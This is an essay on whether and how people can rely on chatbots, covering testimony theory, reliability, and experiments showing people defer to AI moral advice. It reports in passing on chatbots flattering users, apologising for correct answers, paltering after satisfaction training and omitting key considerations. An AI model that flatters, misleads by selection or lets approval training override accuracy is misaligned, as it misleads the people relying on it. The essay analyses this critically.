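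This is a real loss. If a pharmacist wrongly tells Anna that she can safely take two medicines together, she has grounds for a complaint, and the prospect of complaints gives him a reason to be careful. She can also answer a worried relative by saying that the pharmacist told her. With a chatbot, she may have nobody to hold responsible for the answer, and if the relative asks why she believes it, she has to defend her decision to rely on the chatbot.

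But a chatbot's answers can still be evidence on the assurance view. Moran holds that telling provides a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence, so the ordinary evidence remains even when that reason is missing. Taking responsibility for a claim also doesn't make a speaker reliable. Anna's colleague guessed that the meeting was at three, yet he gave her his word as fully as someone who had checked the calendar. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to Moran, proposes that listeners use evidence to interpret and respond to a speaker's claim to authority, even though the act of telling isn't itself evidence. If so, a sensible listener has to consider how well placed the source is to know, whether or not it can give its word.

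### Testimony or an instrument reading?

Most theories of testimony exclude chatbots. Freiman finds three assumptions behind this. A testifier must intend to tell people something, and we must be able to judge it as a rational and responsible agent. It must also be possible to trust the testifier, in the sense that it could betray that trust, and not just to rely on it as Anna might rely on a bridge. Lackey also restricts testimony to persons, so anyone who uses Stella to defend chatbots takes the argument further than she does.

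The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", because they sound like a person making statements when nobody is. But she also says, in a passage that Freiman quotes, that passengers who learn the voice is automated have as good a basis for believing the announcements as before. This seems right, and it is very close to the reliability reply. The passengers' confidence rests on how the railway runs its announcements, since that, rather than the voice, is what makes them reliable.

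Freiman doesn't think chatbots are instruments either, because philosophers discuss instruments in terms of signs and indicators, whereas a chatbot produces sentences. He proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state something, a machine must generate and deliver it without another person's direct involvement, and it must seem to the listener like something a human would produce. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as testifiers, calls this kind of approach the Revisionary Stance because it revises concepts or invents new ones to suit AI.

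The new category may help describe what happens when people talk to machines, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to believe, because a program that produced random claims in a pleasant human voice would meet all three conditions.

Petruzella looks instead at how people behave with chatbots. Following the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker, he distinguishes informants, whom we question and hold to standards, from mere sources of information such as thermometers. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. He concludes that in ordinary conversation we already treat chatbots as informants. He admits that his evidence, which includes introspection and product design, isn't formal social science.

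Even if he is right about how people behave, the behaviour may be a mistake. When Anna tells a colleague that he has the wrong time and he apologises, she has some evidence that he was wrong, because he would probably have disagreed if he had been sure. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users might apologise for a correct answer, so its apology is much weaker evidence. The colleague may also remember the correction next week. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that in a chat without lasting memory, a correction improves the answers in that conversation but has no effect on later ones.

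Comparing a chatbot to an instrument is therefore better on the question of honesty, but it makes chatbots seem much easier to test than they are. A thermometer measures only temperature, so we can learn a lot about its accuracy from a few readings in ice and boiling water. A chatbot answers questions about tenancy law, birthdays and chess openings, and its record on one subject may be a poor guide to its record on another.

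### Reliable about what?

Suppose a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. It gets 891 of the 900 questions about well-known topics right, but only 59 of the 100 about obscure ones. A user who asks an obscure question and relies on the overall figure of 95 per cent will be far too confident in the answer.

She faces what epistemologists call the generality problem. Any answer belongs to many classes, such as answers about medicine, answers about doses, and answers about doses of this drug for small children. The chatbot may have a different success rate in each class, and she can't tell from the figures alone which class to use.

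Reynolds suggests judging an answer by how the facts could have reached it. He thinks critics who follow Frankfurt are wrong to focus on whether a system cares about the facts, and says that his own diagnosis "asks for a route, not a better attitude". In one of his examples, a calibrated laboratory instrument reports, "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", and an error can show up in the instrument's logs or in later checks. A model working only from its training text might produce the same sentence because laboratory reports often contain such figures. The sentence may be true in both cases, but the amount of lead in the sample influences it only in the first.

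Training text can still link a model's answers to the facts indirectly, because it contains the results of people measuring things, arguing and correcting one another. A model can inherit some of the benefit, but only if those people were correcting one another for accuracy. Propaganda also leaves strong patterns in text, because its writers adjust it to persuade an audience or please a party. After training, later events can affect the model's answers only if it receives new information, such as a search result.

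Reynolds predicts from this that a model without tools should be strong on subjects with plenty of stable text, and weak on recent events, obscure sources, local observations and exact quantities. It should also preserve general patterns better than exact details such as quotations and lists of authors. He proposes experiments to test his account but doesn't report results from real systems.

One recent case fits the last of them. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes how his book about truth went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later found 26 quotations in it that didn't hold up, and he blames AI for inventing quotes. This is a single book, but it shows that invented quotations can survive careful editing, because editors can't tell just by reading a quotation whether anyone said it.

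On some subjects, training may fix the answer regardless of the facts. Language models usually deny being conscious. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced this denial through the stages of training and found that its stock wording was almost absent from the text that models learn from first, but common in the small, carefully chosen set of example conversations that developers use later. Models may claim to be conscious if someone tells them to ignore their guidelines, and they often describe a human life when asked for a diary. If a model would give the trained denial whether or not it was conscious, the denial is not evidence either way, like the report from the source that announces a cancellation 60 per cent of the time regardless of the facts. The same model may still be very reliable on other subjects, such as the capital of Canada.

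### What do search and other tools change?

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the December 2022 post calling ChatGPT a "bullshit generator", now expects chatbots to become much more reliable. *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on his keynote to a journalism conference, where he said it is outdated to see chatbots as simple next-word predictors. He called today's chatbots "neurosymbolic systems", meaning language models combined with tools such as web search. He said they now rarely make mistakes that were common a year ago, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and that the remaining problems are "gradually getting solved".

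None of this requires chatbots to start caring about the truth. Narayanan's reasons for optimism are about tools, which give facts a new way to affect the answer. The friend with the watch became informative in the same way, without any change in his attitude.

Reynolds expects search to help with questions whose answers are already written down, such as what a medical guideline recommends, but not with questions that require a new measurement of a particular patient. Even when search finds a real document, the chatbot may cite it for an answer it doesn't support. The index may be out of date, or the system may retrieve only half of the relevant passage, or a passage that is worded like the question but doesn't answer it.

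Asking a chatbot to check its own answer is a weaker remedy than giving it a search tool. If it gives the same answer five times, that may show only that it makes the same mistake consistently, just as five newspapers that copied one agency report are only one source. Reynolds says that a useful checker must not simply repeat the errors of whatever produced the answer. For example, running a program can reveal a fault that the model would have missed however often it reread its code.

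Narayanan's remarks are an expert's forecast, not a measurement. His examples of errors that have become rare are famous ones that developers had good reason to fix, so they are limited evidence about mistakes on obscure subjects. He thinks many people may come to treat chatbots as a "truth oracle" in about a decade, though he added that he wasn't calling this inevitable or good. According to Lichtenberg, a Pew survey this year found that 10 per cent of Americans already do so. Narayanan expects chatbots to settle "virtually all" factual questions, such as who is running for office, and to leave contested questions to journalists. His case for chatbots as a source of evidence is therefore strongest when somebody has already published the answer.

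### How can a user tell?

A chatbot may be reliable on a question even if the user has no reason to think so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether a hearer needs grounds for thinking that a source is reliable, or whether it is enough that the source is reliable. Some philosophers think that we are entitled to believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt. Even if they are right about people, the entitlement may not extend to machines, particularly if we can't trust a machine the way we trust a person.

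Grounds for trusting a source matter to someone deciding whether to act on its answer. Suppose Anna can't tell which of two sources she is consulting and thinks they are equally likely. One reports a cancellation 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 20 per cent of the time when there isn't. The other reports a cancellation 60 per cent of the time regardless. Averaging the two, her chance of hearing about a cancellation is 75 per cent if there is one and 40 per cent if there isn't. A report should then raise her probability of a cancellation from 0.5 to 0.75 / 1.15, or about 0.65. If she knew she had the better source, it would rise to 0.82, so her uncertainty keeps her from taking full advantage of that source even though it is no less reliable.

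She usually can't tell from the wording of an answer which source she has. Landes says that chatbots state false things as confidently as true ones. To the extent that they do, by Bayes' theorem, a confident tone shouldn't change how likely she thinks an answer is to be true. People's tone isn't a perfect guide either, but a colleague who hasn't looked at the calendar may at least hesitate.

Anna can get better grounds from outside the answer. She can follow a link to the railway's website, or ask about trains whose times she already knows and see how often the chatbot is right. She shouldn't assume that it is as reliable on refund rules, because it may answer those questions from old training text instead of a live page. As she keeps using it for train times, she learns more about its accuracy, because she finds out at the station whether each answer was right. She can't build up the same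 kind of record by asking whether to forgive her brother, because nothing will settle whether the answer was correct.

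## Can the listener's own judgment make up for the source's indifference?

Anna has no such record when she asks about her brother, but she can judge the reasons the chatbot gives. If it suggests that he may have been ashamed to ring her, she can ask herself whether that fits what she knows of him. Ethan Landes and several colleagues use this point to answer the critics. They accept that language models are bullshitters, but argue that this needn't trouble a listener who judges the reasons for herself.

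### Telling someone and showing her

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) distinguishes deference from inspiration using the example of two people deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij notices that it has started to rain, and he can let Sonja know in two ways. If he tells her, she defers to him, believing him because she trusts him. If he points at the window, she learns the same thing, but he has prompted her to turn round and see the rain for herself, which the paper calls inspiration.

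The difference matters if she later finds a reason to doubt him. Suppose she learns that Rahij hates walking and will say anything to stay indoors. She no longer has much reason to believe it is raining if she had only his word for it, but she still has good reason if she saw the rain herself.

Landes and his co-authors trace the distinction to the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1957 contrasted telling someone something with showing it to her or getting her to think it. *Moral testimony* (Hills 2019) applies a similar distinction to moral teaching. "Transmission" is ordinary learning from testimony and gives the learner second-hand knowledge, while "propagation" gives her first-hand knowledge. Landes adopted Hills's terms in a 2023 paper about how philosophers learn from one another's work. Someone who accepts an argument in a philosophy book has usually followed the steps and found them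 convincing, rather than taking the author's word for the conclusion. She could have done so even if the author had stopped believing them.

Deference lets people learn things they could never check. Nobody alive saw the fall of Constantinople, but we can know from historians that Constantine XI was the last Byzantine emperor. What we can learn by inspiration depends on our own patience, knowledge and abilities, but inspiration demands much less of the source. In another of the paper's examples, Sonja, a biologist, has a running joke with Rahij. Whenever they meet, one tells the other, "I read your new paper, you really messed up the stats". One day Rahij's joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises she did make a mistake. Rahij knew nothing about the mistake and wasn't making a serious claim.

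Landes and colleagues add that there need not be a speaker. Sonja could have found her mistake just the same if she had only thought she heard the joke in gibberish from a colleague's text-to-speech program. This reply therefore doesn't depend on the disputed question of whether a chatbot ever really says anything.

It also differs from the reply that compares chatbots with thermometers, because it doesn't need the source's words to vary with the facts. Rahij makes his joke whether or not Sonja's statistics are wrong, so hearing it shouldn't make her think a mistake is any more likely. She gets a reason to think so only when she looks at her analysis.

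### What a listener can check

In his essay on AI and bullshit, Landes imagines looking at Monet's *Haystacks* with a companion in a Chicago museum. Impressionist art bores him, but he wants to sound engaged, so he says the village in the background depicts both stasis and change. His companion studies the painting for a few minutes and decides he is right, because Monet has kept the village out of focus, as a constant presence that is still subject to the same passage of time as the haystacks. When Landes admits he was bullshitting, she can reply "so what?" If she had just taken his word for it, his confession would have left her with no reason to believe what he said.

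His friend who claims to have slept for three hours is different, because nobody can go back and watch him sleep. Landes uses the term "epistemic reach" for what a person could find out for herself if she were motivated and put in the time and effort. The village in the painting is within his companion's reach, unlike his friend's sleep. Landes thinks this is the important difference between the two cases, not that one speaker was lying and the other bullshitting.

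Many things are within our epistemic reach. Landes could find out whether his neighbour's horses are grazing by looking out of the window. He needed a review to notice that the horror film *Longlegs* uses long, wide-angle shots to create dread in scenes where the characters are in no danger. With many years of training, he could learn enough physics to run his own experiments. He recommends using chatbots only for things we can check, such as computer code, which we can run, and moral arguments, which we can think through.

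The physics example suggests that being able to learn how to check a claim isn't enough. With years of training, a patient could learn to check much of what she is told about medicine, but she will still have to take someone's word for tonight's dose. She is protected only by the checks she actually makes. It would be safer to use chatbots for things we *will* check, and to remember that some checks are partial. A programmer who runs a piece of code learns that it works on the inputs she tried, but it may still fail on others.

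The painting is also a weaker example than the rain. If Landes had said that the village depicts stasis and *not* change, an obliging companion might have studied the painting for just as long and agreed with that too. By Brown's test of adding a "not", she would then have understood nothing. Landes assumes that his companion saw something that was there, and if she did, his example works. But she can check his claim by looking at the painting only if she could have disagreed after looking.

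### The claim that bullshit is irrelevant

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) give the boldest version of this reply in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They agree with Hicks, Humphries and Slater that language models produce advice without any concern for truth, and they think this makes deferring to a model particularly inappropriate. But if someone changes her mind because of the reasons in a model's answer, they say that its "bullshit" nature "is irrelevant", because what matters is her own judgment as she considers those reasons.

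The paper gives the example of a friend who says that buying a certain bike would be a terrible idea. You may see no reason to defer to him, since he doesn't know your taste in bikes. He then reminds you that you only want to cycle five flat, paved miles to work, and that this is a top-end mountain bike with full suspension. It would be slow, uncomfortable and a waste of money. You can now see for yourself that he is right. The paper also quotes a satirical headline, "Heartbreaking: The Worst Person You Know Just Made A Great Point".

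The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If a listener believes something because a source said it, a reason to doubt the source is also a reason to doubt her belief.
2. If she believes it because she has judged the reasons for herself, her belief rests on her own judgment and not on the source's word.
3. A source's indifference to truth is a reason to doubt its word, but not a reason to doubt her judgment.
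4. So if she has judged the reasons for herself, the source's indifference gives her no reason to doubt her belief.

This doesn't imply that people usually judge the reasons for themselves, a question the same paper investigates in experiments. It also describes a pure case, and Landes, Francis and Everett acknowledge that someone might decide against the bike partly because of her friend's reasons and partly because she trusts him, which philosophers call partial deference. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* also complicates the division by arguing that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly deferential.

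If a listener defers only partly to a source, the argument still holds, but only for the part of her confidence that rests on deference. Suppose a chatbot's advice raises Anna's confidence that she should turn down a job from 50 to 80 per cent. The reasons it gives account for 20 of the 30 points, and the recommendation itself accounts for the other 10. If she then remembers that the chatbot is indifferent to truth, she has a reason to give up those 10 points but not the 20. In practice, she may find it hard to tell how much of her confidence came from the reasons and how much from the recommendation.

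### Advisers that ask questions

If judging reasons is safer than deferring, developers could try to build advisers that encourage users to judge for themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai discuss "artificial moral advisors", AI systems intended to make their users morally better. They distinguish an "authority machine", which gives people verdicts to follow, such as to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, from an "inspiration machine", which helps people make up their own minds. They argue that even if an authority machine always gave good advice, its users would be no better at moral reasoning without it, just as drivers who rely on a navigation app are slow to learn their way around.

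The purest authority machines are "exhaustive" advisers, which would take over moral decisions entirely. In 2001 Eric Dietrich argued that machines would become so morally superior that we should let them replace us. James Gips had suggested, more modestly, that machines could guide human decisions because they would be impartial, consistent and tireless.

"Auxiliary" advisers leave more to the user. In a proposal by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, the user enters her own ranking of values, and the system recommends actions that fit them. It also monitors her and her surroundings and warns her about anything that might distort her judgment. Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini later proposed a version in which moral experts set limits, so that nobody could use it to get immoral advice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that neither version makes people question the values they started with.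 People already tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so they may not think much before following a system that applies those values.

The three philosophers prefer the "Socratic" adviser proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, which has no preset values. It would ask the user why she holds a view, whether that is her last reason, what she means by a word, and whether she realises that two of her claims contradict each other. It would provide relevant facts, point out biases and faulty inferences, and give examples of how other people had acted in similar situations. They also favour iSAGE, a 2024 proposal by Giubilini and others, including Voinea herself. It would be a language model fine-tuned to act as a person's "digital ethical twin". It would analyse her past decisions and tell her what she seems to value, so that she could consider whether she lives up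 to it.

Users may still defer to a machine that asks questions instead of making statements. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai point out that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can be a way of telling someone what to do. Statements can also prompt thought: if a machine asserts that eating steak is right because it will bring the user the most pleasure, she may start to wonder how good a reason pleasure is. A great deal therefore depends on how she treats the answer, which a designer can influence but not control. Even with a Socratic adviser, she will often have to take the facts on trust.

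For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers at American universities, some of whom tried GPT-4 during the interview. None thought the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. They found the models too neutral and detached, and too passive and servile. Ye and colleagues suggested developing models with more consistent views and more initiative. They also cited studies in which models improved people's reasoning by asking them questions.

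Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so the interviews are weak evidence of what current chatbots can do. Servility would still be a serious fault in a Socratic adviser, which has to press people on points they would rather avoid. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai admit that people can find it infuriating to have their inconsistencies exposed, and that they expect AI assistants to make their lives easier. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings may therefore train it to stop asking the questions that would help users most.

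### Can she tell good arguments from bad?

A listener benefits from judging the reasons for herself only if she is reasonably good at it. Suppose a chatbot gives Anna 100 arguments, 60 of which are sound, meaning that their premises are true and their conclusions follow. She accepts 80 per cent of the sound arguments (48) and 40 per cent of the unsound ones (16), so 75 per cent of the arguments she accepts are sound. If she accepted every argument, the figure would be 60 per cent.

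Now suppose the chatbot writes so well that its unsound arguments seem as good as its sound ones, and she accepts 80 per cent of each. She accepts 48 sound arguments and 32 unsound ones, so 60 per cent of those she accepts are sound, the same share as if she had accepted everything. Her judgment has added nothing, though she may feel discerning because she rejected a fifth of the arguments. If she still accepted 80 per cent of the sound arguments but 90 per cent of the unsound ones, she would do slightly worse than by accepting everything, because only 57 per cent of those she accepted would be sound.

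These figures show how much she gains by judging the arguments, which depends on how differently she responds to good and bad ones. We can't use them to work out how many false beliefs she would end up with, because some of the unsound arguments may have true conclusions.

The quality of the chatbot's arguments also matters. Suppose Anna goes back to accepting 80 per cent of sound arguments and 40 per cent of unsound ones, but now only 20 in every 100 are sound. She accepts 16 sound arguments and 32 unsound ones, so only a third of those she accepts are sound. She is judging as well as before, but she should be much less confident in an argument that has convinced her. The quality of the source would make no difference only if she never accepted an unsound argument.

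Facts about a source can therefore give the listener some reason to doubt her own judgment. If she learns that most of its arguments are bad, she should look again at the ones that persuaded her. Indifference to truth is only indirect evidence that most of its arguments are bad, since a source that doesn't care about truth might still usually produce sound ones.

A listener can't tell whether a reason is good by how convinced she feels. Landes reports that when GPT-4o gave advice on a moral dilemma for one of his research projects, he said "oh", and his uncertainty about what to do disappeared. He may well have recognised an excellent reason, but someone who falls for an elegant bad argument may feel the same way.

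Training on human ratings may also make a chatbot's bad arguments more attractive if raters miss the flaws. In that case, the chatbot's indifference to truth, combined with training for approval, would affect the judgment listeners rely on to protect themselves.

Landes and his co-authors could answer that deferring takes judgment too, because a listener has to decide whom to trust. If a chatbot sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, she may find it easier to judge its argument than to judge the chatbot. She can also test the argument harder, for example by asking the chatbot to argue for the opposite conclusion. If she finds both arguments equally convincing, she learns that finding the first one convincing was little evidence for its conclusion.

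Suppose that doing this every time would reduce the share of unsound arguments Anna accepts from 40 to 20 per cent, without making her reject any more of the sound ones. If 60 of every 100 arguments were sound, she would accept 48 sound ones and 8 unsound ones, so about 86 per cent of those she accepted would be sound. The actual benefit would have to be measured, and it probably varies by subject. She may be better at judging arguments about her own commute than arguments about pensions.

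### Who chooses the arguments?

A listener who judged every argument perfectly could still go wrong, because the chatbot chooses which arguments she sees. The chatbot advised Anna not to sign the lease because clause nine makes her liable for roof repairs, but it didn't mention that clause fourteen limits her liability to £100 a year. She checked everything it told her, and it was all true, but she may still turn down a good flat.

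If she asked what was wrong with the lease, the chatbot may simply have answered that question, without trying to mislead her. But training can make selective answers more common. For example, Liang and colleagues' shop assistants paltered more after training for customer satisfaction.

The problem is worse when the considerations have to be weighed against one another. Suppose eight equally important facts bear on whether Anna should forgive her brother, five in favour and three against. If the chatbot mentions all three against but only one in favour, the case looks three to one against forgiving him, when it is five to three in favour. She can't correct this by weighing the four facts she was given more carefully, because the mistake comes from the four that are missing.

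In both examples, Anna is still partly deferring to the chatbot. She has read clause nine, so she knows it makes her liable. But if she concludes that she shouldn't sign, she is also relying on the chatbot to have mentioned anything else in the lease that matters. She hasn't judged that herself, and she may not have noticed she is assuming it.

A defender of the reply can fairly say that this happens with all advice. A sincere friend can only mention what occurs to him, and he may never have read clause fourteen either. Anna is also better off knowing about clause nine, provided she reads the rest. A chatbot may even widen what she considers. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai note, researchers found that professional Go players improved after seeing how AI players approached the game. A chatbot might similarly suggest moral considerations that people tend to miss, although a Go player can test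 a new strategy by seeing whether she wins.

This answer works better for the lease than for the quarrel. Anna can read the whole lease, but nobody can give her a complete list of the considerations that bear on forgiving her brother. She can ask for the strongest case on the other side, or talk to someone who knows them both. Consulting a second chatbot may help less, because two models trained on similar text may leave out the same things. A Socratic adviser has the same problem, since it chooses which questions to ask. If it asks whether her brother ever apologised properly, she will think about his apology, and perhaps not about her own part in the quarrel.

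### Is it worth checking?

Before a listener can judge an argument, she has to decide whether to spend time on it. In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that who wrote the argument matters to that decision. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his explanation of why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and thinks journals should reject AI-written papers.

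Schwitzgebel agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But readers have limited time, and often limited expertise, so they need some indication of what to read and how closely to check it. He thinks that knowing an expert wrote a text provides this, and calls it "evidence about evidence". On his view, it would be a reason to take the expert's text more seriously than identical text from a language model.

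He believes that human experts think differently from language models, and better, and that the experts' choice of words reflects sensitivities they may not be aware of. He also doesn't think it is enough for an expert to approve a model's draft, because once a roughly suitable word is on the page, it is easy to accept it without looking for the right one.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai make a similar point with a second version of their story about the statistics. This time Rahij jokingly asks Sonja whether she ran the right tests, and she laughs and forgets about it. Later Billy, a colleague well trained in statistics, asks her the same question in the same words. She now has good reason to check, because Billy is sincere and knows what he is talking about.

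To see why, suppose that checking takes ten minutes, and that there is a mistake on one in 50 of the occasions when Rahij makes his joke but on one in four of the occasions when Billy asks. If Sonja checked every time, she would spend an average of 500 minutes for each mistake she found after Rahij's jokes, and only 40 for each one she found after Billy's questions. She would be sensible to ignore Rahij, even though the mistakes he prompted her to find would be just as real.

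Landes, Voinea and Uszkai conclude that an inspiration machine needs enough credibility for people to think its suggestions worth considering, but not so much that they simply obey it. If it has too little, people will roll their eyes, as we do at "known bullshitters". On their account, a chatbot's reputation for bullshit can therefore stop people from ever considering its reasons.

Kenny Easwaran, a reader of Daily Nous, gave another example. Someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI told him they had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but the person at OpenAI thought only about ten were worth reading, partly because many of the others were so badly written. The estimate is second-hand, but it illustrates how a correct argument may not be worth the time it takes to read.

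Another reader had always assumed that a hard passage by a human author would make sense after enough effort, but had no such confidence in a hard passage by Claude. One of the philosophers Ye and colleagues interviewed likewise said that readers may give published texts more trust and charity because their authors have usually spent a long time on the problem.

It is less clear what journals should do about this. Dale E. Miller, also commenting on Schwitzgebel's argument, said that publication in a leading journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it matters little whether a human wrote the paper. Someone else replied that published papers vary so much that it still helps to know the author. Daily Nous separately reports that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article largely written by an AI and, after this experiment, decided to prohibit AI-authored content.

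Unlike a journal editor or a busy professor, Anna has asked for the advice, and she has to think about her brother anyway. Reading a few suggestions takes her a couple of minutes, so it may be worthwhile even if most of them are useless. She may not be able to ask an expert. Schwitzgebel says he isn't calling for a blanket rejection of language models in philosophical writing. But his argument gives her a reason to listen first to a friend who knows her brother, if she has one, because that friend's suggestions are more likely to be worth thinking about.

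It also matters how quickly and conclusively someone can check a claim. Matthew Braham, another commenter, pointed to a report that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Mathematicians immediately began checking the counterexample, which they can do by calculation without knowing much about where it came from. Patrick Lin replied that philosophy usually has no clear, verifiable answers. Most personal advice is closer to philosophy than to algebra in this respect, so it is more important to know whether the source is worth listening to.

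The chatbot's indifference is therefore "irrelevant" to some of Anna's beliefs but not to others. Suppose she learns, after reading clause nine, that the chatbot would have given the same warning about any lease. She still has good reason to believe that she would be liable for roof repairs, because she can read the clause herself in plain English. If the clause was obscure and she accepted the chatbot's interpretation because it sounded reasonable, she should read it again. She should also read the other clauses before she decides, since she can no longer assume that the chatbot picked out the ones that matter. For her next lease, she might ask someone else which clauses to read first.

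## Do people weigh an AI adviser's reasons or simply follow its recommendation?

Anna could be confident about clause nine because she had read it. Someone who accepts a chatbot's warning just because it sounds sensible is deferring to the chatbot. Landes and colleagues ran three experiments on everyday moral advice to test whether people weigh an adviser's reasons or defer in this way.

### Does it matter who gives the advice?

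In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read six dilemmas. In one of them, someone agrees to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then discovers they could get $300 online. Each participant read four sentences of advice on every dilemma, and the advice either always favoured the selfish option or always favoured the altruistic one. They then used a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic) to mark what should be done.

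The selfish advice about the laptop said that the uncle would "likely understand your decision as a smart financial move". The altruistic advice said that keeping the promise "reinforces trust and integrity". GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. It made no significant difference whether they thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from Shields, although they rated Shields as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100).

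This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The paper's figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −13 to 9 points for the difference between the two advisers' influence, which is roughly the range of differences that would fit the data. The advice had an effect of about 13 points, so one adviser could have been much more persuasive than the other without the experiment detecting it.

The next experiment was a harder test of the source's influence. Its 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried "AdviceAI", a version of GPT-4o instructed to give either useful or useless advice. When someone asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it suggested "daily interpretive dance sessions" and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version's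 advice at −33 and the useful version's at 38.

Finally, everyone returned to the original dilemma, read a passage of advice from the first experiment, presented as if AdviceAI had just written it, and answered again. The paper's estimates imply these average changes.

| Earlier advice from AdviceAI | After selfish advice | After altruistic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17.6 points more selfish | 6.2 points more altruistic |
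| Useless | 17.6 points more selfish | 11.5 points more altruistic |

The adviser that had recommended dancing was, if anything, slightly more persuasive. Allowing for chance, its bad record probably reduced its influence by no more than about a fifth, so this result is much firmer than the one about Shields. But the size of the changes may not be typical of AI advice, because Landes and colleagues chose these two dilemmas after seeing that advice about them had worked in the first experiment.

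Participants did notice the bad record, and still rated the useless version as less trustworthy at the end. But a single sensible answer raised its quality rating from −33 to about 1. They seem to have judged the latest answer with little regard for the earlier ones. That is a poor habit when a source is only sometimes reliable, because its record may be the best guide a user has.

The source of the advice also made little difference in an experiment on moral dilemmas. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Participants read one of these answers, then judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts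 it towards one person or pushes a stranger into its path. The advice changed their judgments whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor".

Afterwards, 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to which advice they had read, so they can't all have been right, and they seem to have underestimated the advice's influence. The researchers counted only the 767 of 1,851 people who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was, so the results describe people who were paying attention.

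### Do good reasons add anything?

People who ignore the source of advice might be judging the reasons on their merits, as defenders of chatbots recommend. To test this, Landes and colleagues changed the reasons in their third experiment. They gave 663 people the useful version of AdviceAI, then advice that always favoured the selfish option.

One group read the same reasons as before. Another read a bare recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make up the length. The remaining group read absurd reasons. They were told that laptops "are known to become sentient" and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that "mythical fortune-telling squirrels" predicted that selling for more would make the seller a legend.

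The bare recommendation made answers 6.9 points more selfish. The averages in the paper imply that good reasons made them about 10 points more selfish. Absurd reasons instead made answers 6.9 points more altruistic.

A recommendation with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than a bare one, but the experiment didn't show that the two were equally persuasive. The published statistics imply that good reasons added about 3 points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly −1 to 7). At the top of that range, good reasons would have doubled the recommendation's effect. The safest conclusion is that a large part of the effect, possibly all, didn't depend on the reasons.

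Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found even less sign that reasons help. The paper is almost certainly the preprint of their 2026 journal article, *Justification optional*, which has the same design and number of participants (1,269). They used the version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge. Some participants read ChatGPT's recommendation with its argument, and others read it with the argument deleted. The table shows the percentage who then thought it right to push the stranger.

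| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78 | 19 | 59 |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77 | 23 | 54 |

Deleting the argument didn't reduce the influence of the advice in either case. The differences were smaller for ChatGPT, perhaps because its name put a few people off. The difference was also smaller for ChatGPT in the 2023 experiment, at 38 points compared with 55, and that contrast narrowly missed statistical significance.

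Krügel and colleagues think people accept advice because it relieves them of a painful choice, and justify accepting it afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible than those who followed identical advice from the moral adviser (4.31 against 3.79 out of 6 when the advice came with an argument). On this account, those who followed ChatGPT couldn't appeal to the adviser's authority, so they persuaded themselves that the advice was convincing.

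People could have followed the advice because they found it plausible, even if the random assignment worked perfectly. The researchers say this explanation would require the assignment to have failed, but the plausibility ratings come only from people who followed the advice. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's authority may follow its advice only if it strikes her as plausible, while someone who respects the moral advisor may follow his advice anyway. ChatGPT's followers would then give higher ratings than the moral advisor's.

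### Advice that "seems good enough"

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's recommendation as long as the advice "seems good enough". They compare this to skimming a chatbot's draft email for obvious mistakes before sending it. People read the advice closely enough to reject talk of sentient laptops, but if nothing looks wrong, they give weight to the recommendation just because the AI made it.

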